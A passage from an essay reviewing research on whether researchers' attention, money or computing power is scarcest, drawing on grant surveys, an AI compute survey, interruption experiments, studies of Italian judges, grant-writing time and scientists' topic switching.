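Their abstract concludes that "money is much more valuable than time", but "time" here means the number of years a professor has to spend the grant, so the finding isn't evidence against the idea that attention is scarce. A longer grant doesn't add hours to her working week, which averaged 50 hours in this sample, or reduce her teaching and committee work. To learn how she values attention, the survey would have had to ask something like how much of the grant she'd give up for a year without teaching.

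Researchers may even want money because it frees their attention. Grants can pay part of a professor's salary and so release her from other duties, which Myers and Tham list as one reason to prefer a larger grant. They also asked professors whether they would spend none, some or a lot of a hypothetical grant on each of several categories. From the answers, they estimated that professors would spend a bigger share of a larger grant on their own salary and training, and a smaller share on other people's salaries. By their coefficients, making a grant ten times as large would raise the shares for own salary and training by about 2 percentage points each and cut the share for other people's salaries by nearly 3 points.

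Myers and Tham suggest two possible reasons. Professors may be unable to find more people to hire, or their own time may be their main constraint, which a larger grant lets them ease. Either reason would fit the view that attention is scarce, but the survey can't distinguish between them. The shift is also small, and most of the extra money in these plans still goes to the usual expenses, including other people's salaries.

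In 2015 part of NIH offered scientists a similar trade-off in real life. Its new grant lasted about 30% longer than the standard one and came with more stability, more flexibility and less administration, but it cut scientists' total funding by 10% to 20%. Some scientists were happy with the exchange, while others warned that they might have to lay people off. The second group was worried about a shortage of money, and that worry was probably justified for a laboratory with staff to pay.

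### Computing power and AI researchers

In AI research, much of the argument about money is about computing power. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed AI researchers about computing power in June and July 2022 (*Compute Survey 2022*). The resulting report, *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023), is the source people most often want for the claim that AI research needs talent more than hardware.

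In a survey of more than 400 researchers reported by CSET, more respondents named talent than computing power as important to a project's success, as a priority if they had more funding, and as a limit on which projects they pursued. They also gave up on projects for lack of data more often than for lack of computing power. Academics and industry researchers gave fairly similar answers, even though academics spent less on computing. *Resource Democratization*, a 2024 conference paper, reports the same ranking from more than 500 participants, but it uses the same survey and so isn't independent confirmation.

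Computing power did shape the projects that went ahead. *The AI innovation race*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, reports that over three quarters of the researchers cited insufficient computing power when asked why they had revised a project. Perhaps they chose questions according to the people and data they had, then shrank the experiments to fit the hardware. The summary also reports that 59% thought computing power had contributed most to AI progress over the previous ten years, while 40% expected it to do so over the next ten. It adds that CSET warned about self-interest and self-importance in such answers, since researchers who say that talent matters most are talking about themselves.

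There are two more reasons not to rely too heavily on the survey. First, "talent" is broader than attention, because a group can fix a shortage of skilled people by hiring if it has the money and such people exist. Second, the survey is best read as a record of what researchers thought in mid-2022, some months before ChatGPT came out. Those who used the most computing power were already more worried about getting enough, and more often made it their top spending priority. If heavy use has become more common since then, the average answer may have changed even if researchers with similar computing use would still answer the same way.

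A survey of opinions also can't show how well a laboratory can replace one input with the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures this, and it equals 1/(1 − θ), where θ comes from the averaging formula. Fixed proportions correspond to a σ of 0, and Jones's median field has a σ of about 0.5. When σ is well above 1, a laboratory can largely make up for a shortage of researchers with more computing power.

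In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made what they call the first empirical estimate of σ for frontier AI research, to find out whether AI systems that do the work of AI researchers could speed up progress without more hardware. In their baseline model, computing power and labour are strong substitutes. But in an alternative model, which accounts for the growing amount of computing power that frontier-scale experiments need, σ is about 0.

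The disagreement comes from the models' different definitions of the input. A common way to estimate σ is to measure how far firms shift towards an input when its relative price falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and a laboratory responds by buying a hundred times as much of it per researcher. That implies a σ of 2. Now suppose that the laboratory's largest models have also grown, so that a full-scale experiment needs a hundred times as much computing power. Each researcher can then run no more full-scale experiments than before, and each experiment costs ten times as much relative to her wages.

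| | Counting computing power | Counting full-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Amount per researcher | 100 times as much | Unchanged |
| Price relative to wages | One tenth | 10 times as high |
| Implied σ | 2 | 0 |

In the right-hand column, the laboratory can't do without its experiments, so it runs the same number per researcher despite the higher price. Both columns describe the same laboratory and the same purchases. Which one is closer to the truth depends on whether small experiments are a good guide to what happens in large models. The left-hand column is closer if researchers can learn a lot from cheap tests, and the right-hand one if many ideas can be shown to work only at full scale.

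Neither answer shows that attention is the scarcest resource. If σ is high, computing power can replace researchers, so a shortage of researchers needn't slow a laboratory down. If σ is near 0, whichever input runs out first limits progress, and the estimate alone doesn't show which one that is. More thinking without more computing power would then achieve very little. Whitfill and Wu had limited data, especially on research computing and wages, and they hope to run randomised trials. Their estimates also concern research labour in general, so they can't show whether an hour from a senior researcher is harder to replace than an hour from a junior one.

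Later theory suggests that part of the trouble was treating computing power as one input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) divides it into computing power for experiments, for running AI systems that help with the research, and for training new models. A laboratory that spends more on running AI systems is in effect buying more labour, which is worth less if only people can do some parts of the work. Spending more on experiments gives its researchers more to think about. The same budget for chips can therefore relieve a shortage of attention or make it worse, depending on how the laboratory uses them.

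Economists haven't settled how these inputs combine. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, cites Whitfill and Wu on the possibility that experiments are a bottleneck but leaves it out of its own model, which only covers whether AI can replace human thinking. For a safety researcher, which input is scarcest probably depends on the project. Someone who can test an idea on a small model is in roughly the position the CSET respondents described, where good people are harder to find than hardware. But a researcher who wants to know whether a safeguard still works when a developer trains a frontier model may have a clear question and plenty of time to think about it, yet be unable to run the experiment.

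## Experiments on interruption and task switching

Experiments provide the most direct evidence on the focus claim, that scattered thinking holds individual researchers back, because experimenters can interrupt people at random or make them change tasks. Studies of grants compare scientists with different amounts of money, so they can't show how divided attention affects a scientist. But most of these experiments use short tasks that are much simpler than research.

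In the simplest laboratory studies, people alternate between two small tasks, such as judging whether a number is odd and whether a letter is a vowel. They respond more slowly just after a switch, which is the basic form of switching cost. Interruptions of only 2.8 seconds also increased errors in a sequential task, in an experiment cited by *Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam*, an article about mobile phones and distraction. A researcher may similarly lose her place in a proof, but she can usually find it again within a few minutes. Delays and errors this small matter for research only if they add up and people can't make up for them.

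### Faster work under interruption

Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, found that people can make up for interruptions, at least for a while. In their experiment, 48 people, mostly German university students, played a human resources manager just back from holiday. Each participant answered three batches of 12 emails and was told to be quick, correct and polite. One batch was uninterrupted. During the other two, a "supervisor" phoned or sent an instant message about every two minutes. In one of these, the supervisor's questions were about the same subject as the emails, such as how many employees were in the department that day. In the other, they were about something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees.

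| | No interruptions | Questions on the same subject | Questions on another subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Average number of errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Stress, on a scale of 1 to 20 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration, on the same scale | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

The times in the table exclude the minutes people spent answering the supervisor. The interruptions therefore added no time beyond their own length, and people made up a little over two minutes of that. This is the opposite of what the focus claim implies.

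Mark and colleagues think people sped up because they expected to lose time to the supervisor. With questions on the same subject, they spent 11% less time on the emails, but they also wrote 7% less. The measures of quality were fairly crude. The errors were mostly misspellings and typing mistakes, and the politeness score, which barely changed, counted greetings and polite words. A hurried researcher might write an equally clean paragraph with a weaker argument, and neither measure would detect the difference.

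The higher stress ratings came after only about 20 minutes of interrupted work. Mark and colleagues couldn't say whether people would get used to the interruptions or the strain would build up. People may also have slowed down just after each question and hurried the rest of the time, which total times can't show.

In contrast, *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time*, a 2010 working paper by other researchers, reports that interruptions made people slower but didn't affect their stress. So even for simple tasks, we can't assume that people who expect interruptions will work faster.

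### Attention residue

*Why is it so hard to do my work?* (Sophie Leroy, 2009) studied how well people did a new task after switching from another, whereas the email experiment measured how well they carried on with the same task after an interruption. In two experiments, Leroy found that people had trouble turning their attention away from an unfinished task and did worse on the next one as a result. She calls the thoughts that stay with the old task "attention residue".

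Participants in one of Leroy's experiments did a word task and then appraised CVs. According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, those who finished the word task under time pressure did better with the CVs than those who hadn't finished it and those who had finished it without time pressure. The people who had worked under pressure were the most confident that they had completed the first task, and Leroy thinks this sense of closure let them move on.

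Leroy later ran four more studies with Theresa Glomb. The Minnesota Daily reports that one was a survey of 202 employees at large companies in the American Midwest. In two of the others, people who had to leave a task struggled to focus on the new one and did it less well. Lawyerist's *Combatting attention residue when faced with interruptions* describes a remedy that Leroy and Glomb tested. Before switching, one group quickly wrote down where they were in the first task and what they planned to do next. They had less attention residue during the second task than people who switched without writing a note. These results support the original finding, but they aren't independent replications, because Leroy worked on all four studies.

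Appraising CVs is closer to research than answering routine emails is, because it involves weighing evidence, somewhat like refereeing a paper. But in these experiments, switching harmed performance on the second task. If a researcher leaves a half-finished analysis for a meeting, the residue makes her worse at the meeting. Her research suffers only when she returns to it with the meeting still on her mind, as Graham did with fundraising.

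A research problem can also stay unfinished for months, so a researcher may carry residue from it into everything else she does. Graham would probably call this ambient thought and want more of it. The habit can help or hurt, depending on whether the unfinished problem or the task at hand matters more in a given job.

### Two weeks without mobile internet

In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) asked people to block mobile internet on their phones for two weeks while keeping calls and text messages. According to FIAMC's *Turning Off Internet on Your Phone Improves Attention, Mental Health, and Well-Being*, the trial enrolled 467 iPhone users and lasted a month, and one group started the block while the other waited. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results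 afterwards.

People's attention improved on the gradCPT, a computer test in which they have to keep responding correctly to a stream of gradually changing images. Castelo and colleagues say the gain was as large as the decline from ten years of ageing, or about a quarter of the gap between healthy adults and adults with ADHD. The gain could still be small if scores decline slowly with age. Mental health and well-being also improved.

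Only 57% of participants installed the blocking app and only a quarter lasted the full two weeks, according to the McCombs School of Business, where one of the researchers works. Pamela Ferdinand, in an article on the trial, writes that those who kept to the block for at least ten days had started with better attention and mental health than the others. Participants also knew that the study was about smartphones, which may have changed how they behaved. A blocking app is cheap, but the low completion rate suggests that people find it hard to give up mobile internet.

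The trial is encouraging for anyone who wants to concentrate better, but its attention test has little in common with working on a research problem. A founder could respond correctly to every image in a test and still think about investors in the shower. The improvement could also have come from better mood or sleep, in which case the phone's interruptions wouldn't be the main problem.

Evidence that a phone distracts people just by being nearby is weaker. *Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam* cites two early experiments in which a phone's presence reduced working memory and the ability to solve new problems, even when people didn't check it. Some later researchers confirmed this, while others found no effect or got inconsistent results. In one study, the phone's presence seemed to help in some contexts.

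### Two projects at once

Juggling tasks delays their completion on average, even if switching between them takes no mental effort. *Don't spread yourself too thin* (Coviello, Ichino and Persico, 2010) gives the example of a worker with two jobs that each take ten days. If she does one after the other, she finishes them on days 10 and 20, an average of day 15. If she alternates daily, she finishes them on days 19 and 20, an average of day 19.5.

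The gap grows with the number of projects. For n projects that each take d days, the average finishing day is d(n + 1)/2 if she finishes each before starting the next and nd − (n − 1)/2 if she rotates daily. With five ten-day projects, the average is day 30 if she does them one at a time and day 48 if she rotates.

Time lost to switching makes alternating between projects worse. Suppose a researcher works eight hours a day and loses an hour whenever she picks up a different project. Alternating then delays the second project by several days as well. But alternating is better if she has to wait during a project. Suppose switching takes no time, but each day of work on a project has to be followed by a day of computing before she can continue. Working on one project at a time leaves her idle every other day, whereas alternating lets her work on one project while the computing for the other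 runs.

| | First project finished | Second project finished | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | Day 10 | Day 20 | 15 |
| Alternating daily | Day 19 | Day 20 | 19.5 |
| One after the other, an hour lost per switch | Day 10 | Day 21 | 15.5 |
| Alternating daily, an hour lost per switch | Day 23 | Day 24 | 23.5 |
| One after the other, a day's wait between working days | Day 19 | Day 38 | 28.5 |
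| Alternating daily, a day's wait between working days | Day 19 | Day 20 | 19.5 |

With no waiting and no switching cost, both schedules produce two finished projects by day 20. In the earlier notation, f(1) equals 2 × f(½), so concentrating brings the first result forward but doesn't raise output. Finishing the first project early matters if other people can build on the result or if it will soon be out of date, but not if both projects are due at the same conference on day 20.

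### Judges with too many open cases

Coviello and colleagues looked for this effect among judges at a labour court in Milan, using 58,280 cases filed between 2000 and 2005. The court assigned new cases by a daily lottery, so judges received similar work. Even so, the slowest judge took an average of 398 days to finish a case and had 275 open at a time, while the fastest took 178 days and had 116 open. Judges with more open cases tended to take longer to finish each one, with a correlation of 0.93. Hearings per day, a rough measure of effort, had almost no correlation with the time taken.

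The correlation of 0.93 is weaker evidence than it looks, because slow work leaves more cases open, whatever makes it slow. In the long run, a judge's average number of open cases equals the rate at which she closes them multiplied by the average time each one stays open. If two judges each close 100 cases a quarter, but one judge's cases stay open twice as long, she will have twice as many open on average.

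The lottery allows a better test. Judges had to hold a case's first hearing within 60 days, so a judge who drew many new cases came under pressure to open more of them about two months later. Judges who had to juggle more cases for this reason took longer to finish similar sets of cases. In later work on the same court, Coviello and colleagues estimated that 1% more juggling made cases last 2% longer. But drawing many cases also gives a judge more work, so the estimate depends on how well their statistical model separates the effect of juggling from that of workload.

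Coviello, Ichino and Persico also offer an explanation for why judges open too many cases. Their 2014 paper, *Time Allocation and Task Juggling*, models a worker whose clients or colleagues each press her to start on their project first. Each of them gains from pressing her, but if she gives in to all of them, everybody waits longer. A researcher with four co-authors, each pressing for a different project, is in much the same position.

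Critics in the Italian judiciary replied that judges couldn't work on fewer cases at once. Bray, Coviello and colleagues (2016), in *Multitasking, Multiarmed Bandits, and the Italian Judiciary*, answered them with a field experiment at the labour court of appeals in Rome. Judges there scheduled one hearing at a time, so after each hearing a case went to the back of the queue. A judge usually came back to it about nine months later, after seeing more than 500 others, and had to spend much of the hearing reviewing her notes.

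In January 2011 six judges began to estimate how many hearings a new case would need and to book them all at once, at least six weeks apart. Another 44 judges carried on as before. Bray and colleagues estimate that the change shortened the average case by 111 days, or 12%, compared with the other judges' cases. The six judges had closed cases at the same rate as the others before the change, and closed about 11% more per day than them afterward.

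Their decisions may have improved too. About a year in, the judges reported forgetting fewer facts. The share of their rulings appealed to Italy's supreme court fell by 3.8 percentage points relative to the other judges, though the drop was between 1.5 and 2.5 points in other versions of the estimate.

The president of one section of the court volunteered and persuaded her five colleagues to join, so Bray and colleagues didn't choose the six judges at random. To check whether chance could explain the results, they assigned judges to imaginary treatment groups 10,000 times. In their stricter model, only 368 of those assignments showed larger gains than the real group in both speed and the share of hearings that finished a case. The six judges' hearings also became slightly less frequent relative to the other judges', so harder work doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Judges eventually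 run out of backlog, so they can't keep closing cases at the faster rate, but the shorter waits can last.

Like a judge, a researcher who returns to a project after nine months has to reread her notes, and she may no longer remember why she rejected an obvious approach. However, a judge in Rome could have a fairly good idea of how much work was left on a case, because the average hearing lasted 20 minutes and the average case needed 2.3 hearings.

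In Bray and colleagues' model, a judge should see a case through if each hearing makes it more likely that the next one will finish it. That was true in Rome, where 29% of first hearings finished a case, compared with 37% of second and 45% of third hearings. If the chance fell with each hearing and judges forgot nothing, it would be better to rotate among cases. Someone who has written most of a paper is in the judges' position, since each week brings her closer to the end. But a researcher who has spent six months on a problem without progress may mainly have learned that it is hard, so the model gives her much less reason to keep going before trying something else.

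### When switching helps

Taking a break from a hard problem, which psychologists call an incubation period, can also help people solve it. In a typical experiment, everyone works on a problem, but some people set it aside for a while before trying again. *Does Incubation Enhance Problem Solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009) combined earlier experiments and found a positive effect overall, though some individual studies had found none. *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) combined 52 studies and estimated an effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an average person who took a break would beat about 65% of people who didn't.

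This fits Graham's account of answers that arrive while he is doing something else. Sio and Ormerod found that breaks helped more after longer preparation, and more on tasks with many possible answers than on puzzles with words or pictures. Breaks helped less if people filled them with demanding work. A walk therefore looks like a better break than a second research project, which takes up much of the same thought. The effect doesn't prove that the mind keeps working on the problem in the background, because people may just forget a wrong approach that was holding them back. A second project might serve that purpose fairly well.

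Switching can also make use of time that people would otherwise waste. Bray and colleagues cite two studies, by Aral and colleagues and by Kc, that recommend moderate multitasking so that workers have something to do while one task is on hold. In another study they cite, Staats and Gino found that bank employees were more productive when their work varied from day to day. The Rome judges each kept about six weeks' worth of cases open, because lawyers needed at least six weeks to prepare between hearings.

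Some interruptions are useful because of what people learn from them. Mark and colleagues cite a field study of research managers, by Hudson and colleagues, which found that interruptions could be beneficial. In an earlier field study by Mark and colleagues, office workers said that interruptions about their current task helped, while other interruptions disrupted it. Their email experiment found no such difference, but the supervisor in it only asked questions and never offered anything that would help with the emails. A colleague who interrupts to point out a bug in the data might save a researcher a month of work, and an experiment that measures only the time lost to interruptions would not detect that benefit.

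### From minutes to months

For short tasks, there is good evidence that switching can slow people down, that an unfinished task can distract them from the next one, and that breaks help somewhat with creative problems. It is less clear, even for office work, whether interruptions delay people by more than the time they last.

None of these experiments tested whether full attention to a project produces more than twice as much as half attention, as Kuhn's advice assumes. The Rome trial comes closest, because it followed professionals in their real work for more than three years. Cutting the gap between hearings from nine months to six weeks was a large change, and the judges closed 11% more cases for a time. That gain is useful, but it doesn't show the steep rise in output that Kuhn's tiers imply. It isn't evidence against a steep rise either, because the judges still had far too many cases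 for any single case to become their top idea.

It's hard to say whether switching disrupts researchers' work more or less than it disrupts the work of people in experiments. Researchers returning to a problem have to recall far more detail than someone returning to a batch of emails, and working faster probably doesn't make up for the interrupted thinking. But researchers can often choose when to switch and leave themselves notes, and they have weeks to make up for a lost morning. To settle the question, someone would have to assign researchers at random to one project or two for at least several months, then have experts judge the results without knowing how many projects each researcher had.

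## What scientists' time records and publications show

Surveys of scientists' hours and records of their publications can't replace an experiment that assigns projects at random, but they do cover real research.

### Hours that don't go to research

Even professors whose jobs include research spend well under half of their working week on it. In a survey in Iowa's public university system, tenured and tenure-track professors reported working 54.8 hours a week, with 21.6 hours on research, scholarship and creative work, 22.1 on teaching and advising, and about 11 on everything else (Inside Iowa State, *Report shows how a faculty work week is spent*, 2019).

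Administration also takes up some of the research hours. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, a joint body of American funding agencies and the institutions they fund, surveyed the leaders of federally funded projects in 2005, 2012 and 2018. For the first survey, it invited 23,325 researchers to fill in an online questionnaire, according to *The FDP Faculty Burden Survey* (Rockwell, 2009). Loma Linda University's *FDP releases final version of the Faculty Burden survey* (2014) puts the number surveyed at 6,295, or 27% of those invited.

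*2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014) reports the second survey. Its most commonly quoted figure is that project leaders spent an average of 42% of their research time on administration instead of research, as given in *Researchers Just Want to Do Research!* (2020), a blog post by Kuali, a company that sells software to universities. If the same share held for the professors in Iowa, their 21.6 hours would include only about 12.5 hours of actual research.

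The 42% may be too high. The response rate in 2012 was 26%, according to slides from the Federal Demonstration Partnership, whose stated aim was to reduce administrative burdens. Researchers who resented paperwork had more reason to reply, and perhaps to overestimate how long it took. If the people who didn't reply spent only 30% of their research time on administration, the true average would be about 33%, which is still a lot.

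These surveys count hours, but the focus claim is also about what researchers keep thinking about afterward. An expense form and a dispute with an ethics board may each take an hour, but the dispute could occupy a researcher's thoughts for a week, as Newton's quarrel did. If the 42% is roughly right, many project leaders are short of attention, but a funder could relieve some of the shortage by paying for administrators.

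### Writing grant proposals

In *On the time spent preparing grant proposals*, Herbert, Barnett and colleagues (2013) estimated how much time Australian researchers spent applying to the country's main medical funding scheme in March 2012. They asked 51 offices at universities and research institutes to pass on a short survey, and 30 agreed. The final sample was 285 researchers, who had submitted 632 proposals. Of those proposals, 21% won funding, the same rate as in the scheme overall.

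A new proposal took an average of 38 working days, counting everyone who worked on it, and a resubmitted one took 28, for an overall average of 34. At 230 working days a year, the 3,727 proposals took about 550 years of work. Herbert and colleagues estimated the salary cost at AU$66 million, or 14% of the scheme's budget. Only 731 proposals won funding, so researchers spent about 173 working days on applications per funded proposal.

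Much of this effort seems to have done little to help the funder choose. Proposals were 80 to 120 pages long, and nine of those pages held the key scientific information. Spending ten more days on a proposal didn't raise its chance of success, though researchers may have spent longer on proposals they knew to be weak. Applicants with several proposals ranked them by how much they deserved funding. In the 174 pairs where one of an applicant's proposals succeeded and another failed, the applicant had ranked the successful one lower 92 times.

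Herbert and colleagues relied on applicants' memories and couldn't check them. They asked soon after the deadline and before anyone knew the results, so disappointment gave no one a reason to exaggerate, but people can misremember without a motive. In *If You Can't Measure It, You Can't Manage It*, a researcher who began logging his hours describes being stunned that each proposal took him 80 to 100 hours. He had also believed that resubmitting an old proposal was much faster than writing a new one, but his log showed barely any difference. The Australian researchers might also have overestimated the time they saved on resubmissions, which they put at ten days.

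In *To Apply or Not to Apply*, von Hippel and von Hippel (2015) surveyed 113 astronomers and 82 psychologists about several years of applications, and also found that time spent on a proposal was unrelated to its success. *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, however, reports that funded applicants had spent longer than rejected ones, but this crude comparison doesn't adjust for other differences. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* describes a small Australian scheme that asked for much less text.

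| Source | Lead applicant's working days per proposal | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert and colleagues | 27 (new), 21 (resubmitted) | Recalled within about two months |
| *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* | 25 (median) | Survey of applicants |
| von Hippel and von Hippel | About 15 | Recalled over several years |
| *If You Can't Measure It, You Can't Manage It* | About 11 to 13 | One researcher's log |
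| *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* | About 7 | Applicants' estimates, short form |

(The entries for the log and for von Hippel and von Hippel convert hours at 7.5 to the day.)

The scheme with the short form gave small grants, which totalled about AU$1.2 million over four rounds. If its 228 eligible applicants each took the average time, they spent roughly 1,630 days applying, or 135 days for every AU$100,000 awarded. The figure for the main medical scheme, which had far longer forms, was about 28 days. A funder that wants to save researchers' attention therefore has to consider grant size and the odds of success as well as the length of the form.

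### Peer review

In *A billion-dollar donation*, Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021) used public data to estimate that journal reviewers worked more than 100 million hours in 2020. They describe this as over 15,000 years, a figure that assumes 24-hour days. A hundred million hours is about 58,000 Australian working years.

That total is enormous, but it's spread over a very large number of people. *Scientific sinkhole* draws on a survey of reviewers, who passed the questionnaire on to colleagues. They reported spending about four hours on a first review and two on a repeat review, and did roughly six first reviews and three repeats a year, or 30 hours in total. In a survey described in *The political economy of academic publishing*, Austrian social scientists reported spending 7.35 hours per review and doing about 7.5 reviews a year, or 55 hours. Even this is little more than an hour a week,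 much less than administration seems to take.

The Austrian survey also contains a more direct sign that reviewers' attention is scarce. The average scientist received 16.7 requests to review in 2019 and accepted fewer than half. Some refusals were probably sensible, because the paper was outside the scientist's field, and an editor can ask someone else. But each refusal takes up the editor's time, and the second choice may know less about the subject.

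### The cost of changing topic

Publication records let us follow attention over a whole career. *The pivot penalty in research*, published in *Nature* in 2025 by Ryan Hill and co-authors, is the largest study of what happens when scientists move away from their earlier work. As Yang, Ke and colleagues (2023) explain in *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact*, Hill's measure of a move is based on journals. It compares the mix of journals behind a new paper with the mix behind the author's previous work. If a and b are lists of the shares that each journal has in the two mixes, the distance is

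distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A distance of 0 means the mixes are identical, and 1 means they have no journals in common. If a physicist's earlier papers drew 80% of their references from one physics journal and 20% from one statistics journal, a new paper that drew equally on both would be at a distance of 0.14. One that reversed the proportions would be at 0.53.

Hill and co-authors applied this to 25.8 million papers and a similar measure to 1.7 million patents. According to Academica's summary, *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*, the impact of researchers' new work fell steeply the further they moved from their earlier work. The pattern held across fields and career stages and grew stronger over the decades.

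The penalty is better evidence that senior attention is specialized, as Faggin's was in the microprocessor example, than that dividing attention harms research. A scientist who drops one topic and takes up another may give the new one her full attention, but she lacks knowledge of it. Money may not easily draw experienced people into a new field, since Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, cite earlier work in which scientists avoided large moves even when substantial grants were available for a particular topic.

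Working on several topics at once is closer to what Graham and Kuhn warn against. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018) found in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* that it has become more common. They studied 3,420 physicists who had each published at least 50 papers in the American Physical Society's journals. They linked any two papers by the same physicist that shared a reference, and treated each cluster of linked papers as a topic. They counted a switch whenever two successive papers belonged to different clusters.

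Physicists who started more recently worked on about as many topics over a career as earlier ones, but switched between them more often. Earlier physicists tended to stay with a topic for a long time before moving on, while later ones worked on several at once. This is consistent with Jones's finding that lone inventors became less likely to change field, because his fields were broad categories of technology and these topics all lie within one physicist's work.

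The most productive physicists switched topics less than average in the first 12 years of their careers and more than average after that. Physicists with the most citations per paper switched less at every stage. The early-career results therefore fit the focus claim, but the later ones fit it only if we judge output by citations per paper rather than number of papers. A senior physicist may also only appear to switch more because her name is on the papers of several students, each of whom works on one topic.

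### Who switches, and how far

Other researchers have found that switching is correlated with more citations, not fewer. Yang and colleagues think the findings conflict partly because scientists with past successes are less likely to switch and are also likely to do well in future, which makes switching look harmful even if it isn't. When they controlled for past success, the negative correlation between frequent switching and later citations disappeared from their data.

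They also measured how often scientists switch topics separately from how far they move. A count of switches treats a move from statistics to machine learning the same as a move from acoustics to lasers, and a measure of distance can't distinguish one large move from many small ones. They measured both in the first part of each scientist's career, and citations in the later part. Scientists who moved often between closely related topics did best, receiving up to 19% more citations per later paper than others. This is compatible with the pivot penalty, which is about how far scientists move.

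A scientist who copied them wouldn't necessarily gain 19%. A person who sees connections between neighbouring topics might both move often and write good papers. Yang and colleagues tried to address this by looking at scientists whose habits changed drastically, since such a change was probably deliberate. Those who became frequent short-distance movers did gain, but people also change their habits when they get a better job or new collaborators. Hill and co-authors had a stronger check for their own question. They looked at outside shocks that drew researchers into new areas, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, and still found a penalty.

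Xiang and colleagues studied people who change discipline before they have built much of a research career. Their data cover 171,347 applications for doctoral places at one large public university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's previous degree was in a different subject. After allowing for grades and other characteristics, a move of average distance between disciplines lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points from a baseline of 15%, about as much as a 0.06-point drop in undergraduate grades on a four-point scale.

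Among those who enrolled, the changers also graduated more slowly, at a rate 10.7% lower at any given time than that of students who had stayed in their subject. They published about as much and their papers received about as many citations, with no sign of more exceptional successes to make up for the delay. These students had little reputation or professional network to leave behind, so the delay suggests that part of what people lose by changing field is the time it takes to learn a new one.

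Selection could hide a larger loss in publications. If admissions committees hold changers to a higher standard, those they admit will be unusually able, and might publish as much as their classmates only for that reason. But changers had slightly lower grades when they applied, and grades may not reflect everything that would slow them down.

### When the field moves instead

All of this assumes that the old topic keeps its value. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, studied a case where it didn't. In 2012 an image-recognition system called AlexNet started the rapid rise of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, and much of the earlier work in machine learning went out of fashion. Bao and colleagues followed 5,359 scientists who had published at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in the decade before 2013. They used a language model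 to score, from 0 to 100, how similar each scientist's new papers were to her earlier ones.

Before 2013, similarity had no clear relation to citations. Afterwards, in one of Bao and colleagues' fuller models, papers by scientists who scored ten points higher on similarity ranked about two percentile points lower in citations for their conference and year, but these scientists published about 0.3 more papers a year at the two conferences. Scientists who had been successful before the change adapted more slowly. The results cover people who kept publishing at these conferences, though the main conclusions held when the analysis included a newer conference devoted to deep learning.

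In their measure, a scientist who applied deep learning to a problem she had long worked on also counts as having moved. So the results may only mean that a scientist with a hard problem should keep it and change her methods. For anyone who studies AI systems that change within months, this seems at least as relevant as the pivot penalty, which is an average over fields where expertise lasts much longer.

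Relying on citations makes all of these comparisons harder to interpret. A newcomer may get few citations because her work is worse, or because nobody in the field knows her. Zeng and colleagues similarly suggest that frequent switchers look less like leaders in any one area. *Quantifying the dynamics of peak disruption in scientific careers* lists plausibility, originality, scientific value and value to society as separate parts of a paper's impact, most of which evaluators reduce to publication statistics. The choice of measure can affect whether switching looks beneficial. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which switching was associated with more novel and more disruptive research, but possibly fewer citations.

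### Too many papers to read

The absorption claim is about what a whole field can notice. Chu and Evans made the best-known version of the argument in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021). Using citation data, they argued that when a field publishes a very large number of papers each year, scholars fall back on papers that are already well known. Even useful and original new work then struggles to join the canon, the set of papers that everyone in a field knows. Chu and Evans conclude that a deluge of publications "entrenches top-cited papers", in a passage that Narayanan and Kapoor quote in *Could AI slow science?*

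As a field grows, any two of its researchers will have read fewer of the same papers, even if the average paper keeps as many readers. A field with more authors also has more readers, and Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, report that the number of papers doubles every 12 years but that the number of researchers grows even faster. Suppose that everyone in a field reads 100 new papers a year, chosen at random. If the field publishes N papers a year, two researchers will on average have read 100²/N of the same ones.

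| | 1,000 researchers, 1,000 papers | 10,000 researchers, 10,000 papers | 1,000 researchers, 3,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers per paper | 100 | 100 | 33 |
| Share of new papers each person reads | 10% | 1% | 3.3% |
| New papers two people have both read | 10 | 1 | 3.3 |

When a field grows tenfold, each new paper still gets 100 readers, but two colleagues will have both read only one new paper they can discuss, instead of ten. They can still expect each other to know the classics, so an author who wants her reviewers to follow her argument will build on those. This is roughly the risk Narayanan and Kapoor describe when they write that departing from the canon becomes too dangerous.

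Scientists split into specialities, each with its own conferences and smaller canon. This restores much of the common ground they would lose by reading at random across a large field. A new paper can become well known in its speciality without being among the most cited in the whole field. Large fields also tend to be old, and an old field may have a stable canon because its basic results are correct. Citations don't always show where scholars get their ideas, since an author may cite a classic out of habit and take everything else from last month's papers.

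The last column of the table shows a different kind of growth, in which the same people write three times as much. The figure comes from a study of AI and science that Hao, Xu, Li and Evans published in *Nature* in January 2026. *Risky Business*, an article from FQxI, a foundation that supports physics research, reports that they used a language model to find work that involved AI among 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published over three times as many papers as those who didn't, and advanced faster in their careers. But AI tools favoured established fields over the exploration of new ones, so the range of topics narrowed even as individual scientists did better.

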